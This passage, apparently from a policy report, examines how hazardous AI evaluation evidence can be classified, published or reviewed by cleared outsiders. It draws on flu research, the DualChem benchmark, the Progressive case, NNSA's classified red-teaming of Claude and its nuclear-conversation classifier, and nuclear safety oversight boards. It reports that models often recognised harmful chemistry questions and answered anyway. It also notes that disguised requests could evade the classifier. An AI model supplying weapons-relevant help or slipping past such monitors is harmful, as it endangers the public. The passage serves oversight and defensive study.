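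The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. It said the revisions had clarified the results and that new information, some of it not public, had changed its view of the risks and benefits. Michael Osterholm, who had voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting in a way that favoured publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had required Fouchier to obtain an export licence.

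The missing channel cannot explain the whole reversal, because the board also had new information and revised papers. But without a channel, the board's original advice would have kept the details from the health officials who were supposed to use them. Classification would have been little better, because one of the laboratories was in the Netherlands, Fouchier had already described the work at a conference, and editors and reviewers had copies of the papers. The practical lesson for AI developers is that the independent third party McCaslin and colleagues recommend would need secure storage, rules on access and agreements with foreign reviewers before the evidence arrived.

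In March 2012 the government also issued a policy on federally funded research of this kind. If nothing else could reduce the risk enough, an agency could classify the work, withdraw its funding or ask the researchers to redact their paper. These options would give an agency little power over a developer it does not fund. It could still ask the developer to redact a report, but the developer could refuse.

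### Chemistry and DualChem

The legal position in chemistry is the same as in biology, but less of the knowledge is new. Most of the chemical weapons that concern governments date from before 1960, and chemists have published on the underlying reactions for even longer. The forum post *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* notes that structured databases already contain information such as toxicity and volatility data. An official would find it hard to describe the damage from disclosing a fact that anyone can look up. A developer's report might still be dangerous because it sorts and corrects those facts, but the government could classify that collection only if the government had played a part in making it.

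The government was involved in DualChem, a test that Scale AI published in October 2026, but the test's results are public. Scale developed it under a research agreement with CAISI, which the government has since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), and government experts helped decide the test's scope and question types. Chemists then wrote 600 questions about laboratory work, such as synthesis and purification, whose answers could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose.

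Scale ran more than 30 models on the test, and *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that they answered about half the questions correctly on average, with the best reaching about 67 percent. When Scale gave this kind of task to people with chemistry degrees, their scores rose from about 32 percent to about 48 percent with a model's help. The models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway.

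An official might have argued that the work could be classified because the government helped design it, so Scale had partly produced it for the government. Publication was easier because the questions were about ordinary chemistry, not weapons. For the same reason, a 16-point improvement shows that a model can help with useful laboratory tasks, but not how much closer it would bring someone to a chemical weapon.

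Scale has kept the question data private. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's policy work, told FedScoop that models learn widely circulated tests, so a reliable test needs questions they have never seen. This is ordinary company secrecy, so Scale could let a reviewer without a clearance read the questions under a contract, if its agreement with CAISSI allowed it.

### Unpatched flaws

A cyber test may show that a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. If a company ran the test with its own money, the government cannot classify the findings under the executive order, even though weaknesses in systems and infrastructure are one of the order's eight categories of classifiable information. It could classify the same findings if an agency had paid for or carried out the test.

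The order's rules on duration suit this evidence well. Officials who classify information must also choose a date or event that ends the secrecy, and the information is then declassified automatically. If they cannot settle on an earlier point, the default is ten years, or up to 25 if the information's sensitivity requires it. For a software flaw, the event could be the release of a fix, perhaps with some extra time for users to install it. The key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction are among the few things exempt from the usual time limits.

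Classifying a flaw might also delay its repair, because the engineers who maintain the software need the details and many of them work abroad or have no clearance. Security researchers normally tell the software's maker privately, agree a deadline, often 90 days, and then publish. This keeps the details secret during the dangerous period and lets reviewers examine the evidence afterwards. US agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret for intelligence work, so a developer that reports one to them cannot be sure they will want it fixed.

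Some cyber evidence remains sensitive for longer. A record of how a model combined several flaws into a successful attack could reveal a method that works on other systems. The benchmarks under Executive Order 14409 may also have to stay secret for as long as agencies use them, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them. An official would need a different end date for each, because a single date for the whole test report would either release the benchmark too early or keep the repaired flaws secret needlessly.

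### The First Amendment and the Progressive case

Even when a law allows officials to classify private information, the Constitution limits their power to stop someone from publishing it. Courts presume that an order blocking speech in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War.

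The closest precedent for hazardous evidence is *United States v. The Progressive*, from 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a clearance, had worked out the general principles of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wrote an article about them for *The Progressive* to show that secrecy was preventing public debate about nuclear weapons. The Energy Department told the magazine that parts of the article were Restricted Data and asked it to remove them. The editors refused, and the government sued.

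In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin blocked publication of Morland's article. He held that the Atomic Energy Act applied and that the danger was grave enough to justify a prior restraint. Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a country that already had the resources to build a hydrogen bomb do so sooner. Morland's reliance on public sources did not persuade him, because he thought no published source had put the facts together in the same way. Parts of the court record were secret, and Morland and the editors could not read all the evidence against them because they declined clearances.

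The government dropped the case in September 1979, within days of a Wisconsin newspaper printing a letter from another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. *The Progressive* published the article that November. No appeal court has decided whether the government can lawfully treat information as secret from birth when a private citizen works it out independently. The episode also showed that an injunction against one publisher does little once others can make the same discovery, which may be a common problem when many companies have models of similar ability.

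In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) support classifying AI research, with the Atomic Energy Act as the model. But they warn that a ban on publication would count as a "classic prior restraint", so the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They expect the First Amendment to protect academic research and probably commercial research, though courts may protect commercial research less. They also think Congress would have to pass a new law.

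Mark and Scher focus mainly on research that could lead to uncontrollable AI. A working weapons plan taken from a test transcript would be an easier case for the government, because the harm is more specific and the plan resembles the material in the *Progressive* case. The government might still struggle to show that the threat was immediate if an attacker needed months of laboratory work. It would find it very hard to suppress a report that gave only scores and a description of the test's methods.

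Courts have not settled how far software counts as speech. Mark and Scher discuss the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as an academic project in the 1990s and challenged export rules that required a licence before publication. A district court agreed that the program's source code was protected speech, but the litigation ended without a binding precedent. A researcher who wanted to publish the code of a dangerous cyber test could cite the decision but not count on another court to follow it.

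Most developers do not want to publish their hazardous evidence, so these disputes would seldom arise between a developer and the government. Private secrecy on safety grounds has a long history. Mark and Scher describe how the physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld papers on nuclear fission in 1940, before the government required it. The withheld work included a measurement that German scientists got wrong. Outside reviewers are more likely to want to publish, but those under contract have usually agreed to keep the company's secrets, and those who accept a clearance also agree to let the government review related writing before publication.

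Outsiders who have signed nothing have the strongest claim to publish. An academic could pay for access to a commercial model, test it on biological questions and write up the answers, much as Morland did with public documents. The government would have no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act to invoke, and it could not classify the paper if it had not funded or controlled the work. Officials could ask the author to remove dangerous passages, as the biosecurity board asked the flu researchers, but the author and the journal could refuse.

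## What happened when nuclear weapons experts tested AI models in a classified setting?

In April 2024, NNSA staff began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret computing environment to find out whether it would help someone misuse nuclear knowledge. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported the project that November, along with Anthropic's belief that no frontier model had run in such an environment before. By then NNSA was testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the pilot was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not release the findings. The main public result, which came later, was a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign.

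NNSA's specialists would have had to hold back if they had questioned Claude on an ordinary computer, because a well-chosen question can reveal which part of a weapons programme is difficult, and marking an answer as correct may confirm Restricted Data. On a classified system they could ask such questions and compare the answers with what they knew. Wendin Smith, an NNSA associate administrator, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". A month earlier, President Joe Biden had called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

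### Getting results out of the classified room

NNSA could not show Anthropic classified information, which presumably included its most revealing questions and its verdicts on the answers. Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. The agency therefore knew what a dangerous conversation looked like but could not search for one among Claude's users, while the company could search but did not know all the signs. Anthropic, which described the work in August 2025, found this harder than the technical side of the project. The two organisations got round the problem in stages:

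1. NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models for a year in the secure environment.
2. Using what they had learned, NNSA wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which works much like an email spam filter.
4. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign.
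5. Anthropic ran the synthetic prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels.
6. Anthropic refined the classifier in response, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

To protect privacy, Anthropic made more than 300 synthetic prompts instead of using real chats, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

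NNSA shared its knowledge with Anthropic by writing a new document, a list of warning signs, so it did not have to declassify any transcripts. Anthropic says the list was written at "a classification level such that it could be shared with our team" but has not named that level. The list may be controlled unclassified information, or the employees who read it may have held clearances. A list of warning signs is easier to release than a transcript because it can leave out why each sign matters.

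That also meant Anthropic had to take the list largely on trust. If NNSA left out a sign because naming it would reveal a secret, the classifier would probably miss conversations that showed that sign. Testing might not reveal the gap either, since Anthropic built its test prompts from examples that NNSA had also cleared for sharing.

### The classifier's test results

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and did not flag any benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct, which Anthropic announced as "96% accuracy in preliminary testing." Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* highlighted the 5.2 percent of harmful conversations that the classifier labelled benign.

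Anthropic did not publish how many prompts of each kind it used, but a reader can work out the proportions. All the errors were missed concerning prompts, so 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts must equal 3.8 percent of the whole set. About 73 percent of the prompts were therefore concerning. A set of 316 prompts, divided as follows, would reproduce every published figure:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
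|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 219 | 12 | 231 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 85 | 85 |

The headline accuracy depends heavily on this mixture. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have scored 73 percent. The detection and false-alarm rates are more informative, but both come from a small test. With 231 concerning prompts, the true detection rate on prompts of this kind could be anywhere from about 91 to 97 percent from chance alone. A classifier that wrongly flags one benign prompt in a hundred would have about a 43 percent chance of flagging none of the 85 benign prompts in the test.

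A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would matter because dangerous conversations are rare. If users had 100,000 innocent conversations about nuclear subjects and ten dangerous ones, the classifier would flag about 1,000 innocent conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones, and a person or another system would have to sort through them.

When Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic, news from the Middle East had set people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, recognised them as discussions of current events. Anthropic has not published the number of false flags. It reports that the classifier caught its red-teamers, who were sending deliberately concerning prompts and did not know that the classifier was running. This is better evidence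 than the synthetic test, because the red-teamers had not written their prompts to suit the classifier. But Anthropic does not say how many prompts they sent, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from this result.

The published rates probably overstate how well the classifier would do against a determined person. Anthropic describes the synthetic prompts as clear examples, but someone seeking help with a weapon would have reason to disguise the request. Anthropic also refined the classifier through repeated rounds of testing and does not say whether the final figures come from new prompts. If it reused old prompts, the classifier may have been tuned to them. An outsider would need the prompts to settle either point, and publishing them would show people what to avoid typing. NNSA saw the results, but it had helped build the classifier, so it was partly checking its own work.

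### What the tests showed about Claude

None of these figures measures Claude's ability to help with a nuclear weapon. The same classifier could screen a model that knows nothing useful or one that gives excellent advice. The decision to build it might mean the red-teaming had turned up something worrying, but a cautious company might also have built it as a precaution.

The government has revealed little more. NNSA's *Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) credits specialists at Livermore, one of the agency's weapons laboratories, with helping to shape a method that "transformed NNSA's understanding of AI-related risks". The report is an annual review that helps determine the laboratory contractor's fee. In it, NNSA did not name the models, describe the method or say whether the risks now looked larger or smaller.

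The public learns much more about biology and chemistry tests than about nuclear ones. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report that accompanies the model's release, gives experts' ratings of the model's uplift on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Outsiders can dispute Anthropic's reading of the biology scores and ask why the chemists differed so much. The card's summary of findings also covers the risks of a model acting on its own, but contains no nuclear finding.

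Although the Amazon study reported no classified testing, the public can learn more about nuclear uplift from it than from the NNSA project. But Amazon tested novices, so its result shows little about how much a model would help engineers in a state programme. NNSA's specialists are better placed to judge that.

### Does a weapons programme need a chatbot?

Sceptics doubt that the answer matters much. The basic physics of nuclear weapons dates from the 1940s, and all nine nuclear-armed states built their weapons without AI chatbots. The *Progressive* case showed that even a journalist could work out the principles of the hydrogen bomb. The greater obstacle is fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a weapon needs, which a model cannot supply. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, agree that the difficulty of getting this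 material, and the size of the plants that make it, long made secret weapons programmes unlikely. They also discuss the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who expects states to struggle to absorb new technology. Earlier programmes that acquired advanced equipment often stalled because the work was complex, their institutions were weak and they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned on the job.

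Allison and Herzog reply that AI may supply some of that tacit knowledge by guiding less experienced people through the work. A government also doesn't have to import a chatbot the way it would specialised machinery, and it probably already has people who use one. Developers improve their models' mathematics, coding and science for ordinary customers, so abilities useful to a weapons programme may grow even if nobody wants them to. Models might also help produce fissile material, and the last stage, turning it into a weapon, can take place in small laboratories that satellites and inspectors are likely to miss.

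Allison and Herzog are making a forecast. They built a mathematical model of the race between concealment and detection, with starting values of 20 for concealment and 50 for detection. They chose these values to illustrate a consensus that detection is ahead, and measured neither. They give a good reason to keep testing models, but no evidence that a chatbot has yet brought anyone closer to building a bomb.

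NNSA's tests could help to settle the argument, because its specialists know where past weapons programmes ran into difficulty and can check whether a model helps at those points. If it does not, developers could put more of their effort into biological risks. A state could run its own model instead of using Anthropic's, so the classifier probably hinders individuals and small groups more than states. Those groups would also find fissile material hardest to obtain.

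### Other developers and agencies

Anthropic planned to share its approach with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and told FedScoop that those companies could easily adopt it. They would still need NNSA's cooperation, since Anthropic describes the project as a blueprint for developers working in partnership with the agency.

OpenAI worked separately with Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, to assess whether its models could help create biological weapons. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, OpenAI said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on AI safety as the weapons laboratories began using its models, and that it hoped for wider safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The models were to run on Venado, a supercomputer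 on a classified network that Los Alamos shares with Livermore and Sandia, the other two weapons laboratories.

NNSA (2025) announced in August that Venado was running OpenAI's reasoning models to speed up national security research. Scientists may learn a good deal about what a model can do by using it on classified problems, but this doesn't measure how often it produces harmful output when they try to elicit it.

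In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute also began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI describes this as a continuing collaboration that is not tied to any one product launch.

A dispute unrelated to the NNSA project's findings put its future in doubt. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*), after the company refused to drop its rules against using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Agencies had six months to phase the technology out (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and uses of the company's technology,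 but did not say whether the nuclear tests would continue.

Anthropic could keep running the classifier without NNSA, but it would need the agency's help to update the indicators or test a new model against classified knowledge. No private evaluator could lawfully take over that work without government approval. A developer that relies on an agency's cleared experts can therefore lose access to them in a political dispute while its models are still improving.

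CAISI runs the broadest testing programme. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, bringing the total to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The voluntary agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models not yet released to the public.

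Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators can then see what a model can do when it does not refuse, which a test of the public product might hide. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Industry welcomed the May agreements. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said CAISI was the right home for this work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

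It is unclear how much of the testing is classified. Nextgov/FCW reported that the models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing, and did not say how many of the 40 evaluations took place in those environments. The figure of 40 also does not show how many different models CAISI examined, how long it spent on each or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

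CAISI had published some findings, including that the Chinese model DeepSeek lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, before the administration reportedly told it to stop in June 2026. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it had not been released.

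## How do outsiders check nuclear weapons safety without publishing the secrets?

The American nuclear weapons programme has let outsiders with clearances read secret safety evidence and publish their conclusions. In 1990 three physicists reviewed the safety of the weapons for Congress. Since 1988 a permanent safety board has overseen the plants that build and service the weapons. In 2004 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, studied whether terrorists could attack the pools where civilian power plants keep used fuel. All three published criticism of powerful agencies without revealing weapons designs or attack plans. But the safety board lost much of its access in 2026, although its staff have clearances and the law supports its right to that access.

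### The 1990 panel

In spring 1990 the public learned that the weapons laboratories wanted the Air Force to stop loading a short-range nuclear missile, the SRAM-A, onto bombers on runway alert, because a fire or crash might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, asked for an independent review. It chose Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had long advised the government; John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory; and Charles Townes of Berkeley, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser.

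The committee let the panel's three members decide what they needed to see, and the Energy Secretary promised them his department's full cooperation. They received formal briefings and visited a submarine base in Georgia and a bomber and missile base in North Dakota, but had no time to visit Army units. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), addressed three questions: whether the government's process for assuring safety worked, whether its safety criteria were right, and whether the actual weapons met them. The panel answered the first two publicly and put most of its answer to the third in a separate section classified as Secret and Restricted Data.

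The public therefore learned least about the matter that bore most directly on the danger. Even so, the published part contained a good deal:

- Only about half the stockpile had modern protection against accidental arming, which engineers had developed in 1972.
- Only a quarter had a type of explosive that is much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash.
- Better computer models had shown that, for some warheads, an accidental nuclear explosion was a greater risk than designers had believed.
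- The Navy's new W88 warhead lacked the safer explosive, partly because officials had wanted to preserve the missile's range. The panel asked the government to consider a redesign while production was interrupted.

The panel also criticised the people and offices in charge. The Energy Department's top weapons post had been vacant or filled only by an acting head for more than three years. Most members of the existing review groups reported to the armed service that used the weapon, so raising a problem could harm their careers. The panel was concerned that "serious issues that had been known for at least a decade remained unattended". It recommended creating teams to challenge each weapon's design and handling. These teams would include no one from the group that developed the weapon and could take concerns directly to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy.

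Little of this criticism depended on secret physics. A person needed a clearance to find out that the review process was failing, but could explain the failure in ordinary language. A journal reprinted part of the report as *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), so other scientists could examine the reasoning.

The panel also wrote that in any dispute, officials should have to prove a system safe and should not be satisfied with "lack of evidence that it is unsafe". Proposals for AI safety cases now take the same position on the burden of proof. The panel did not think numbers alone could settle whether a system was safe. The government's criteria included odds of one in a million for some accidents, and the panel warned that nobody could confirm such odds for every contingency.

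The panel cannot take credit for the quickest change, because Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM-A missile off alert in June 1990, six months before the panel's report came out. The government had also already begun modifying some nuclear artillery shells. People inside the system had raised concerns about the missile several times since 1974, but it came off alert only after those concerns became public. Later changes are harder to attribute. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a mid-1990s assessment by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, concluded that the panel's concerns had mostly been dealt with, largely because the government had retired the older weapons. The end of the Cold War would have removed many of those weapons anyway. The W88 warhead, however, stayed in service without the safer explosive.

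### A permanent safety board

A temporary panel can't monitor a weapons plant continuously. During the Cold War, the government kept outsiders from overseeing its weapons plants so that production could run as fast as possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). In 1987, a House subcommittee found that widespread safety problems at the main plants threatened workers and nearby communities, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Workers' Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*.

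Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) the following year. It has five seats and had about 90 staff in 2019, and it covers more than 150 facilities at ten sites, according to *DOE and the Safety Board Should Collaborate to Develop a Written Agreement* (2020), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Board checks the safety of the places where people make, assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons, and it may see any weapons information it needs to do so. It does not judge the safety of the weapons themselves, which was the 1990 panel's subject.

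Under the U.S. Code, the Energy Secretary must give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information that the Board considers necessary. The Secretary can refuse an individual who lacks the right clearance or does not need the information for their work. This is the ordinary need-to-know rule, except that the Board decides what its review requires. The Board may not publish legally protected information. It must also examine the design of each new facility before construction begins, when changes are cheapest.

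The Board makes recommendations but cannot fine anyone or shut down a plant. The Secretary must accept or reject each recommendation in writing, publish the decision with reasons in the Federal Register, and send them to committees of Congress. The Board can also demand a report from the Secretary by a set date. It used both powers at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which handles tritium, a radioactive gas used in weapons. After the department rejected a 2019 recommendation to protect workers there from a major accident, the Board required it to report every year on its safety improvements.

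The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board publishes its letters and its staff's regular site reports. In October 2025 it also released the results of an investigation at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. Workers had alleged problems with quality checks on parts that keep nuclear explosives safe during that work. The Board found 19 ways to improve safety. The published results showed that the checks needed attention without revealing how the parts work.

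### The 2018 order

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, a stricter replacement for its manual on dealing with the Board, which it wrote without the Board's collaboration. Dan Brouillette, the deputy secretary, said the old manual was out of date and had blurred the line between the department, which owns and regulates the plants, and the Board, which advises it.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, 2018) objected to the Department of Energy's Order 140.1 because it excluded lower-hazard facilities from the Board's oversight and defined public health and safety to cover only people outside the sites. That definition left out workers, who would usually be closest to an accident. The department also claimed the right to withhold drafts and internal deliberations. The Board's staff found it harder to attend safety meetings at Pantex that they had long observed.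 The Energy Secretary replied that the order did not hinder the Board's work.

GAO concluded that the order restricted access in ways the law did not. Congress had already amended the law in December 2019, 19 months after the department issued the order. The amendment explicitly added workers to the Board's mission, required access regardless of a facility's hazard category, and narrowed the Secretary's grounds for refusal. The department replaced the order in June 2020, and it and the Board signed an agreement on access in 2022. The Board reported no refusals for 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022* (2022). Summers (2025), the acting chairman, again reported none for the first half of 2025.

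### The Board in 2026

Access then deteriorated quickly. Lee (2026), the Board's only remaining member, told Congress in January that the department had not formally refused anything but was slow to respond. For example, the Board's staff spent five months trying to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada where scientists experiment on nuclear material without setting off a nuclear explosion. Meanwhile, NNSA's leaders conditionally approved an exemption from fire-safety rules, although their own experts had concluded that it could not be justified technically.

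On 10 March two senior officials sent a memo telling staff in the department's field offices not to give the Board draft safety standards or internal deliberations, and to refer to headquarters any request that might exceed the Board's authority. The officials argued that the Board is an adviser, that its staff had sometimes overreached, and that the department had to protect the executive's right to deliberate in private.

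The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB, 2026) attached the memo to a letter to the Energy Secretary and replied that the law lets the Board decide what it needs and that Congress had rejected the memo's position in 2019. The Board has the better argument on internal deliberations, because the amended law forbids it to publish such information, which would be an odd rule if it had no right to receive any. The department's strongest point is that the Board has no authority over non-nuclear buildings on the same sites. But the Board says that the department's redactions, supposedly limited to those buildings, also hide information about the nuclear ones.

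The effects soon appeared at the sites. DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) described a "recent trend" of refusals by the Nevada office. In July DNFSB (2026) listed eight explicit refusals over six months and told Congress that its access problems were "the most significant in its history". It had been unable to finish reviewing the electrical equipment that workers use to test nuclear explosives at Pantex.

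None of the eight refusals was based on a missing clearance. Officials said that a meeting was only for NNSA and its contractors, that documents were internal or not yet final, or that the material fell outside the Board's mission. Clearances removed one reason for turning the reviewers away, but officials who did not want them there gave other reasons.

The Board has also lacked the three members it needs for a quorum since January 2025. American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* covered the departure that left Lee as the only member. The president, who nominates members, has not filled the empty seats. Some department officials claimed that without a quorum they did not have to answer certain requests, which the Board disputes. Money is a lesser problem. ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached*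 reported in July that the House defence bill would authorise up to $45 million for the Board.

The dispute was unresolved in late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) covered the Board's complaint that it could not see unredacted reports or schedules of highly hazardous work in Nevada. The department had meanwhile revised 46 of its operating directives, saying it wanted to judge contractors by results, not procedure. In a letter posted by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the department's inspector general to investigate the changes, including whether anyone had consulted independent overseers.

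### The spent-fuel study

After the attacks of September 2001, scientists disagreed about whether terrorists could start a fire in a power plant's spent-fuel pool and spread radioactive material over a wide area. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, thought some outside scientists had exaggerated the danger. Congress asked the National Academies to assess the danger, and the commission and the Department of Homeland Security paid for the study. A committee with access to classified analyses delivered a classified report to Congress in July 2004.

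The public version took nine more months because the Academies and the commission disagreed about how much they could safely publish. In March 2005, before the public could read the committee's findings, the commission sent Congress its own unclassified response to them. The Academies complained that anyone who read only that response would not be fully informed.

The public version, published in April, said that an attack on a pool would be difficult but possible, and could under some conditions start a fire that released a large amount of radioactive material. The committee recommended fairly simple precautions, such as rearranging the fuel and installing water sprays. It also found that restrictions on sharing information were slowing safety improvements. The commission could reasonably object to details that would help an attacker, but it also had a motive to cut embarrassing passages,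 because the committee had questioned its judgment. The *FRONTIER Act*, the House bill on AI auditing, tries to deal with this conflict by letting the Commerce Department review a developer's redactions.

### What made the reviews possible

Four conditions recur in the three cases, though not always in the same form.

| Condition | 1990 panel | Safety board | Spent-fuel study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of access | None in law; the Energy Secretary promised cooperation | In law since 1988, stronger since 2019 | None of its own; Congress requested the study |
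| Sponsor outside the reviewed body | Armed Services committees | Congress created it, but the president nominates members | Congress, though the regulator helped to pay |
| Duty to publish | Congress printed the unclassified part | The law requires public recommendations and replies | The Academies must publish at least an abridged version |
| Members with their own reputations | Three eminent physicists, one a former weapons-laboratory director | Experts whom the Senate confirms; one seat out of five filled | Scientists and engineers whom the Academies chose |

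The Board has by far the strongest legal right of access, but in 2026 it has the worst access. The 1990 panel had no such right, but Congress wanted an answer and the Energy Secretary chose to help. A right of access therefore helps most when someone with power over the agency will enforce it. Congress enforced it in 2019, but in 2026 the Board has had to keep writing letters. These three cases are too few and too prominent to show how often cleared review works, and in other cases secrecy protected mistakes.

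### Would the conditions hold for AI?

The government owns the weapons plants, so it can require cooperation with the Board in the operators' contracts. But federal law requires a contractor to cooperate only as far as its contract provides or the company agrees. AI developers own their models and test records, and their participation in CAISI's testing is voluntary. Even with a clearance, a reviewer of their hazardous evidence would need a new law or a contract that the company could not cancel after a bad finding.

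Officials cannot classify most of a developer's privately owned biological or chemical evidence, so a reviewer could publish conclusions without government approval if the contract allowed it. The 1990 panel's split between a public report and a secret section would still work, with the company's files replacing the secret section. The company would want to remove commercially awkward passages, so someone else would have to decide what to cut.

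Speed is a harder problem. The panel's report came out half a year after the SRAM-A was taken off alert, and the spent-fuel committee took nine months to turn its classified report into a public one. Reviews that slow can still be useful for a warhead, which stays in service for decades. But Executive Order 14409 gives the government a 30-day window to test an AI model, and a developer may release a successor before a temporary panel finishes its briefings.

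A standing body like the safety board would suit AI better, because its staff would already have their access and know the company. They could review a developer's test plans and safeguards before it finished a model, as the Board reviews plant designs before construction. Many faults like those the 1990 panel found would also carry over from one model to the next. For example, if a company's safety staff report to the manager responsible for the release date, they will still do so when the next model is ready.

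Finding members would be difficult too. Foster had run a weapons laboratory, and Lee held leadership roles at the Savannah River laboratory for two decades. Many people who understand nuclear weapons have held clearances for years because most of the work is secret, but people who understand frontier models mostly learned their trade in companies and universities, without clearances. A panel on nuclear uplift would need both kinds of expert, since a weapons scientist can tell whether an answer is right but may not know how to get the best answers from a model. Members who have worked for the organisations under review may also be too close to them. The 1990 panel included Foster, who had inside knowledge, but also Drell and Townes, who had careers elsewhere.

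Two departments hold nearly all the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons, so Congress knows which officials are accountable. The knowledge needed to review AI is more spread out. NNSA has expertise in nuclear weapons, the NSA has expertise in cyberattacks, biological expertise is spread among agencies and universities, and the developer has the transcripts. A reviewer who found a gap in a test might not know who was responsible for closing it.

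The rule about public replies could transfer to AI more easily than the rest. Congress could require a developer's chief executive to accept or reject each reviewer recommendation in writing and publish the reasons, as the Energy Secretary must. A recommendation to test a model again with its safeguards removed, or to give the safety team a direct line to the board of directors, would reveal nothing dangerous. The company could still refuse, as the Energy Department did over Savannah River, but the public would know what it had refused and why.

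Congress would also have to decide who appoints the reviewers. If the president appointed the members of an AI review board, vacancies could leave it without a quorum, as has happened to the safety board, even if its statute did not change. The National Academies choose their own committee members, so an administration that disliked a review could not stop it by leaving seats empty, although it could still withhold clearances.

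## Has classification hidden technical errors?

Classification has kept technical errors from the public and slowed their correction. The two best-documented cases come from American missile defence, and in both, cleared experts had the chance to find the mistakes. In the 1980s the Livermore weapons laboratory relied on a faulty measurement when it told senior officials about an X-ray laser. In 1999 a government-sponsored team of scientists did not check the raw data before endorsing software for telling warheads from decoys. No official inquiry found fraud in either case, although critics dispute the findings.

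### The X-ray laser

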